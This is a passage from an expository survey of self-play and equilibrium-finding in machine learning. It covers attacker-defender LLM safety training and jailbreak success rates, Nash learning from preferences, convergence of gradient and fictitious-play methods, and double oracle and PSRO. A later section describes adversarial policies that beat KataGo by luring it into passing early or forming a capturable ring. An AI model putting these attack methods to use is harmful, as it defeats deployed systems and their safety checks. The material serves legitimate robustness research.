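In the experiments, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave harmful replies to 36.5 percent of WildGuardTest's misleading prompts before training and 2.3 percent afterwards, compared with 25.5 percent for Self-RedTeam. However, the classifier that scored this test also supplied the rewards in Wen and colleagues' training, while Self-RedTeam trained with a different classifier. With GPT-4o as the judge, the strongest automated attacker's success rate fell from 75 to 54.7 percent, compared with 66.9 percent for Self-RedTeam. The methods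 also differ in how they prepare the attacker, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separate weights.

In one test, letting the attacker learn instead of freezing it made the defender more helpful but not safer. The defender trained against a frozen attacker gave harmful replies to 12.7 percent of WildJailbreak's misleading prompts, compared with 19.8 percent for the defender trained against a learning attacker. But it answered only 81.2 percent of ordinary benign prompts on another benchmark, compared with 94.5 percent for the other defender.

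### Preferences that form a cycle

Self-play is also used in learning from human preferences. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Rémi Munos and co-authors treated this as a game between two models that answer the same prompt. If P(a, b) is the probability that a rater prefers reply a to reply b, the first model's payoff is P(a, b) − ½ and the second's is P(b, a) − ½. Each payoff is the negative of the other, so the game is symmetric and zero-sum.

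Suppose that 40 percent of raters rank three replies in the order A, B, C, another 40 percent rank them C, A, B, and 20 percent rank them B, C, A. Each rater is consistent, but the majorities form a cycle. The table shows how often each row's reply beats each column's:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 80% | 40% |
| B | 20% | – | 60% |
| C | 60% | 40% | – |

A common approach gives each reply a single score and trains the model to maximise it. No scores can reproduce this table, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. If raters compare all pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores of the usual kind put A first, since it wins 60 percent of its comparisons. A model that maximises these scores always gives A, which loses to C 60 percent of the time.

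The only equilibrium strategy is to give A and B with probability 1/5 each and C with probability 3/5. Leaving out the factor of 100, the payoffs against this mixture are

A: (1/5)(0.3) − (3/5)(0.1) = 0,

B: −(1/5)(0.3) + (3/5)(0.1) = 0,

C: (1/5)(0.1) − (1/5)(0.1) = 0.

On average, no competing model can win more than half of its comparisons against the optimal mixture of replies. A single language model can play this mixture by sampling its replies, so we don't need a mixture of networks. Because the game is symmetric, the same strategy is optimal for both players, so one model can play both sides without the difficulty that arises when a model must be both attacker and defender.

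Munos and co-authors also penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, which makes the equilibrium unique. Liu and colleagues cite later methods, including SPPO, which builds on the multiplicative-weights rule, and RSPO, which adds other penalties of this kind.

### When existence is too weak a target

When several language models cooperate on a task, the game is not zero-sum, and its equilibria can have different payoffs. Xie and colleagues prove in *DICE* that such games have equilibria, but argue that existence alone is not enough because it does not determine which equilibrium the models will reach.

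Suppose two agents each choose a way of working, X or Y. Both get 2 if they choose X, both get 1 if they choose Y, and both get 0 if they differ. Agreeing on X and agreeing on Y are both equilibria, with total payoffs of 4 and 2. If learning leads both agents to choose Y with probability at least 0.1 in every round, their expected total payoff is at least 0.2 per round lower than if they always chose X. The cumulative loss grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds, even though the agents are at an equilibrium every time.

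Xie and colleagues therefore add a bonus for randomness, weighted by a temperature α. Each agent then chooses an action with probability proportional to e raised to the power Q/α, where Q is the action's expected payoff. In the example, if the other agent chooses X with probability q, the agent chooses X with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(3q − 1)/α)).

At α = 0.1 the agents can still settle near either X or Y. At α = 1 only one equilibrium remains, in which each agent chooses X about 80 percent of the time. The bonus leads the agents to the better option, but they earn about 1.33 each instead of 2 because they sometimes both choose Y or fail to match.

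Xie and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique if the lowest temperature exceeds a constant that measures how strongly the agents' choices affect one another. They note that this condition can be stricter than necessary for large language models, and they use it mainly as a design guide. Their methods beat comparable baselines on six reasoning and planning benchmarks by an average of 4.3 percentage points when only the models' prompts and settings changed, and by 8.5 points with further training.

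## Does training reach the equilibrium that the theorem promises?

Training often doesn't reach an equilibrium. The existence theorems prove that there is one, but not that training will find it, and the result depends on the learning rule. In simple games we can work out which rules converge, and whether the latest strategies converge or only their averages. Go is far too large for such a calculation, but researchers have trained opponents that reliably beat superhuman Go programs, which shows that those programs are far from equilibrium.

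### Gradient steps on xy

Suppose the maximiser picks a number x, the minimiser picks a number y, and the payoff is xy. The only equilibrium is (0, 0). Matching pennies has the same expected payoff if x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1, where p and q are the players' probabilities of choosing heads, but x and y must then stay between −1 and 1.

In gradient training, each player repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that improves their own payoff fastest. With step size η, both players move at once to

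x′ = x + ηy,  y′ = y − ηx.

The cross terms cancel in the squared distance from the equilibrium, which becomes

(x + ηy)² + (y − ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

With η = 0.1, each step multiplies the players' distance from the equilibrium by √1.01, so they spiral outwards and are about 1.64 times as far away after 100 steps. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't stop it. With η = 0.01, the distance still grows by about 5 percent over 1,000 steps.

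Zhang and Yu (2019) proved in *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* that simultaneous steps also diverge when x and y are lists of numbers and the payoff is bilinear. If the players take turns, so that the minimiser responds to x′ instead of x, the quantity x² + ηxy + y² never changes and the pair stays on an ellipse around the equilibrium. The strategies still don't converge, but their averages do. Adding up the minimiser's steps shows that the average of x over T steps is (y₀ − y_T)/(ηT), which tends to zero because y stays bounded.

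The extragradient method makes the latest strategies converge by looking one step ahead. Each player works out where an ordinary step would lead, then goes back and steps in the direction that would be best from there:

x′ = x + η(y − ηx),  y′ = y − η(x + ηy).

This multiplies the squared distance by (1 − η²)² + η² = 1 − η² + η⁴ at each step. With η = 0.1 the factor is 0.9901, and after 100 steps the distance has fallen to about 0.61 of its original size. With η = 0.7 it falls below a millionth of its original size in the same number of steps.

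Optimistic steps have a similar effect but need only one gradient calculation each. Each player uses the previous gradient to predict the next one, so the maximiser moves to x + 2ηy − ηy₋, where y₋ is the minimiser's previous number. With η = 0.1, the distance eventually shrinks by about 0.5 percent a step.

Both methods can be slow when the payoff is much more sensitive in some directions than in others. Zhang and Yu measure this by κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the payoff matrix. For large κ, even the best-tuned extragradient method reduces the distance to the equilibrium by a fraction of only about 2/κ² per step. With κ = 100, halving the distance takes about 3,500 steps.

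Regularisation is another remedy. It penalises each player for moving away from a reference point, for example by changing the payoff to

xy − (α/2)x² + (α/2)y².

Simultaneous steps then multiply the squared distance by (1 − ηα)² + η², which is again 0.9901 for η = α = 0.1. This example is too favourable, because the reference point is already the equilibrium. If the reference point is (1, 1), the steps converge to about (0.11, −0.09) instead of (0, 0). But we can make this limit the new reference point and repeat. Each repetition brings the limit about ten times closer to the equilibrium. *NashPG* (2025) similarly refines its penalty from round to round when training neural networks.

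In finite games, the latest strategies produced by the multiplicative-weights rule can also fail to converge. *Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-sum Games* (2021) cites a proof that an optimistic version converges if the equilibrium is unique. A later revision of the textbook *Online Learning* (2019) describes a convergence result for a related method, and this result doesn't require uniqueness.

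These guarantees assume that the payoff is bilinear, or at least concave in x and convex in y. The payoff rarely has either property as a function of a neural network's weights, and even finding a stationary point is then hard in general. Simple methods can still work in particular games. Martin and Sandholm (2022), in *Finding mixed-strategy equilibria of continuous-action games without gradients using randomized policy networks*, trained networks that turn random noise into mixed strategies for auctions and a continuous version of Colonel Blotto. Simultaneous steps were enough to reach approximate equilibria, and more elaborate dynamics did no better.

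### From naive self-play to fictitious play

In naive self-play, a learner trains only against its latest version. If it starts with rock and learns a best response each time, it then plays paper, scissors, rock and so on. Each version beats the one before it, but the learner makes no overall progress because the fourth version is the same as the first. An opponent who knows the current version wins every round, so each version's exploitability is 1, the maximum. Learners that can randomise may still fail to converge. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) note in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that gradient methods without regularisation generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically in such games.

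In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed around 1950, each player's move in every round is a best response to the average of the opponent's past moves, rather than to the latest opponent. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) works through rock-paper-scissors, breaking ties between best responses in favor of rock, then paper. Both players choose rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on. After 900 rounds, each has played rock 280 times, paper 300 times and scissors 320 times. Always playing rock would earn 20/900, or about 0.022 a round, against this average, and no strategy earns more, so the average has an exploitability of about 0.022. The latest move, played as a strategy, still has an exploitability of 1.

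The lengths of the runs determine the rate of convergence. The first q runs take q² rounds, over which a best response to past play would have gained a total roughly proportional to q. The gain per round therefore falls as q/q² = 1/q, which is 1/√t after t rounds.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages converge to the set of equilibria in every finite zero-sum game. For a game with m rows and n columns, her argument bounds the gap between the ceiling and the guarantee by a multiple of

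t^(−1/(m + n − 2)).

If each player has ten strategies, halving this bound takes 2¹⁸ (about 262,000) times as many rounds. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the true rate is always t^(−1/2), as in rock-paper-scissors.

Daskalakis and Pan found the first counterexample, in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014). Each player chooses one of n options, and the maximiser earns 1 if the choices match and 0 otherwise. The gap can shrink as slowly as t^(−1/n), but only if ties are broken in a way that delays convergence. *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (2019) argued that Karlin's rate probably holds with suitable tie-breaking. It proved this for a class of games that includes this one, provided each player breaks ties by a fixed rule.

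Wang disproved this weaker conjecture with a game that has ten strategies per player and no ties after the first round. The game links three copies of rock-paper-scissors so that play in one copy undoes progress in the others, and the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/3).

In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) then showed that the rate can be arbitrarily slow by constructing, for every k ≥ 2, a game with (k + 1)² − 5 strategies per player in which the gap shrinks as t^(−1/k), again without ties after the first round. They checked the construction in Lean. Play goes through increasingly long phases. After q phases, the number of rounds is proportional to qᵏ and the accumulated gain to qᵏ⁻¹, so the gain per round is proportional to 1/q. For k = 10, the game has 116 strategies per player, and halving the gap takes about 1,000 times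 as many rounds. It remains open whether fictitious play without ties can be as slow as Robinson's bound allows in games with n strategies per player.

Multiplicative weights avoids this problem because it responds less abruptly to past play. With a suitable step size, the gap for its average strategies shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T in every finite zero-sum game. Balandat and colleagues' result for continuous games also concerns average strategies and requires neither convex strategy sets nor concave payoffs.

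We can also speed up fictitious play by changing the weight of each new best response. The ordinary method gives the response in round t a weight of 1/t. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (Markakis and Santorinaios, 2026) instead uses the weight that makes the gap smallest, subject to a small minimum. Without the minimum, the method can get stuck in rock-paper-scissors when both players mix one-third rock and two-thirds paper. Paper and scissors are then equally good responses, and if the method picks paper, adding more of it doesn't reduce the gap. With the minimum, the gap falls in proportion to 1/T, but the constant depends on the game.

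For games with many moves, such as poker, the standard exact approach is counterfactual regret minimisation. It runs a separate low-regret learner at each information state, which is a situation the player can tell apart from the others. These learners keep the regret of the whole strategy low, so the average strategies converge.

### Growing a population of strategies

Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum introduced the double-oracle method in 2003 for games with too many strategies to list. Each player starts with a few strategies, and the method repeats these steps:

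1. Find an equilibrium of the restricted game in which the players may use only the strategies collected so far.
2. For each player, find a best response in the full game to the opponent's equilibrium strategy.
3. If neither response improves on the restricted equilibrium, stop. Otherwise, add the responses to the collection.

When the method stops, neither player can gain from any deviation, so the restricted equilibrium is an equilibrium of the full game. In rock-paper-scissors, players who start with rock add paper, then scissors, and then mix all three evenly. The method must stop in any finite game because there are only finitely many strategies to add, though it may have to add nearly all of them first.

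In a continuous game the method may never stop. In the game of distance, with payoff (x − y)², suppose the maximiser has collected 0 and 1 and the minimiser 0, ½ and 1. In this restricted game, the even mixture of 0 and 1 is optimal for the maximiser, but so are some uneven ones. The method stops at the equilibrium if the solver returns the even mixture, but if it returns an uneven one, the minimiser adds the mean of that mixture and the method continues.

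*Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* proves that the method still converges in the following sense. By compactness, some subsequence of the restricted equilibria (μᵢ, νᵢ) converges weakly to a pair (μ, ν). We can choose it so that the minimiser's best responses yᵢ to μᵢ also converge, to some y\*. Once a strategy y′ is in the minimiser's collection, U(μᵢ, νᵢ) ≤ U(μᵢ, δᵧ′) in every later round, so in the limit U(μ, ν) ≤ U(μ, δᵧ′). By continuity, the same holds for y\*, which is a limit of collected strategies. Continuity also makes y\* a best response to μ. Hence

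U(μ, ν) ≤ U(μ, δᵧ\*) ≤ U(μ, δᵧ) for every y,

and the minimiser cannot gain by deviating. The same argument applies to the maximiser, so (μ, ν) is an equilibrium.

Li, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Solve Asymmetric Combinatorial-Continuous Zero-Sum Games?*, prove that an equilibrium exists and give a double-oracle learner to approximate it. In their games, one player chooses from a finite but huge set, such as all possible delivery routes, and the other from a compact set, such as a range of road conditions. Existence follows from Glicksberg's theorem, since a finite set is compact, but they prove it by refining a grid. Their more useful result allows approximate best responses, because finding the best route is itself a hard problem. If the two players' responses are within ε₁ and ε₂ of the best, and the method stops once switching to those responses would gain the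 players at most ε in total, it reaches an (ε + ε₁ + ε₂)-equilibrium after finitely many rounds.

The experiments covered three problems with 20 locations each and used reinforcement learning to find the responses. The measured gain from deviating fell to 0.05 for a travelling salesman, 0.10 for a delivery vehicle and 0.03 for a guard on patrol. The average payoffs were about 3.3, 7.4 and 2.8 respectively, in absolute value. The true gains may be larger, because the measurements also relied on learned responses, which may not be the best possible.

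Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) apply the same idea to games played over time. Reinforcement learning trains each new response, and the restricted game is a table of average results between the policies trained so far. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that playing the games needed to fill in this table takes most of the running time.

| Method | What converges | Under which conditions |
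|---|---|---|
| Naive best responses | Nothing in general | – |
| Extragradient or optimistic steps | The latest strategies | Bilinear payoff, suitable step size |
| Regularised gradient steps | The latest strategies, to the equilibrium of the penalised game | Bilinear payoff, small enough steps |
| Fictitious play | The averages | Finite zero-sum game |
| Multiplicative weights | The averages | Finite zero-sum game, shrinking step size |
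| Counterfactual regret minimisation | The averages | Finite zero-sum game, perfect recall |
| Double oracle | A mixture over the collected strategies | Exact best responses; finite game, or compact sets and a continuous payoff (along subsequences) |
| PSRO | A mixture over the trained policies | As for double oracle, if training finds the best responses |

### Exploitability in games small enough to solve

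Calculating a policy's exploitability exactly requires finding a best response to it, which means working through every information state. NashPG's evaluation does this for Kuhn and Leduc poker, two very small versions of the game. For larger games, it freezes the policy and trains a new opponent against it. This gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better opponent might exist.

Rudolph and colleagues wrote programs that calculate exploitability exactly, in under two minutes, for five games with millions of information states. One is liar's dice, and the others are versions of tic-tac-toe and 3 by 3 Hex with hidden moves. They compared four methods designed for such games, including PSRO and a neural version of fictitious play, with three general-purpose policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly to increase its reward. Across 7,000 training runs with 350 settings,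 none of the specialised methods did better than the general-purpose ones.

This doesn't contradict the failure of naive self-play, because the general-purpose methods also reward randomness and limit the size of each update. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that earlier studies used too small a reward for randomness, since much smaller rewards are usual when an agent learns alone. The comparison ranks the methods in five games but doesn't prove that any of them converges with neural networks.

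When the policy has a separate entry for every state, regularised policy gradients are guaranteed to reach an ε-equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game in time polynomial in the number of states, according to results that *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites. This guarantee is of no practical use for Go, which has about 10¹⁷² states.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

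KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by self-play and combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. With enough search, it is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze a copy of KataGo and trained an adversary to beat it. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its moves but had no access to the network's weights. The adversary started from random weights of its own and faced progressively stronger versions of KataGo as it improved.

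The first adversary used 0.13 percent as much training compute as KataGo and won 99.9 percent of their games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this tactic and trained a second adversary with less than 14 percent of KataGo's training compute. This one got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won more than 97 percent of games when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level, and 72 percent when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

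The adversaries beat KataGo but lose to amateurs, and KataGo beats the amateurs, so the three form a cycle like rock, paper and scissors. Human experts also learned to use the ring attack without a computer's help, and it works against several other superhuman programs.

Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and each player plays each colour half the time. The value of the game is then 0, and a win rate of 97 percent implies an exploitability of at least 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94, where the maximum is 1.

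Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each:

- **Training on attack positions.** KataGo's developer started a small share of its self-play games from positions that arise in the ring attack.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** Over nine rounds, KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo.
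- **A different network.** Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a vision transformer in place of the usual convolutional network, to test whether that design caused the weakness.

| Defended program | Positions searched per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
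| Attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds, adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91 percent result came from a new attack that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. All the other adversaries in the table used variants of the ring attack. The defences helped. After training on attack positions, KataGo never lost to the original adversary, and the nine-round version, when it searched deeply, was hard for a new adversary to beat. But finding a new attack usually took much less compute than training the defender. The separately trained adversary used less than 5 percent of the nine-round version's compute.

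The nine rounds resemble the double-oracle method, but that method's guarantee doesn't apply here. Each adversary trained against the newest defender instead of an equilibrium mixture, and some adversaries stopped improving well short of a best response. Even with exact best responses, nine rounds would be very few for a game as large as Go.

The vision transformer's losses show that convolutional networks aren't the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible, since a program that only plays opponents of equal strength may never explore certain positions. They didn't test this directly, as they could have by training an equally strong program with PSRO.

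### Strong play without an equilibrium

Self-play can still train programs to play a game well without reaching an exact equilibrium. ELF OpenGo, which KataGo has since overtaken, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. Programs based on counterfactual regret minimisation have beaten professional poker players. AlphaStar reached grandmaster level in StarCraft II with a form of fictitious self-play, and DeepNash, a regularised method, learned Stratego, which has a far larger game tree than Go.

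Self-play also tends to remove the weaknesses that are easy to find, because the learner's copies exploit them during training. Rudolph and colleagues add that in complex games, a policy with low but nonzero exploitability usually wins reliably. The converse is false, since KataGo wins reliably against people although its exploitability is close to the maximum. A program may rarely lose to people who don't know its weaknesses, but it needs a bound on its worst case if an opponent is free to study it.

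The regret bounds apply only if each information state has its own entry in a table, so that learning in one state doesn't affect the others. A neural network uses the same weights for every state and has to generalise from the positions it has seen. After nine rounds of training, KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries in the series but still lost to new versions of the ring attack that human players find no harder to defend against than earlier versions.
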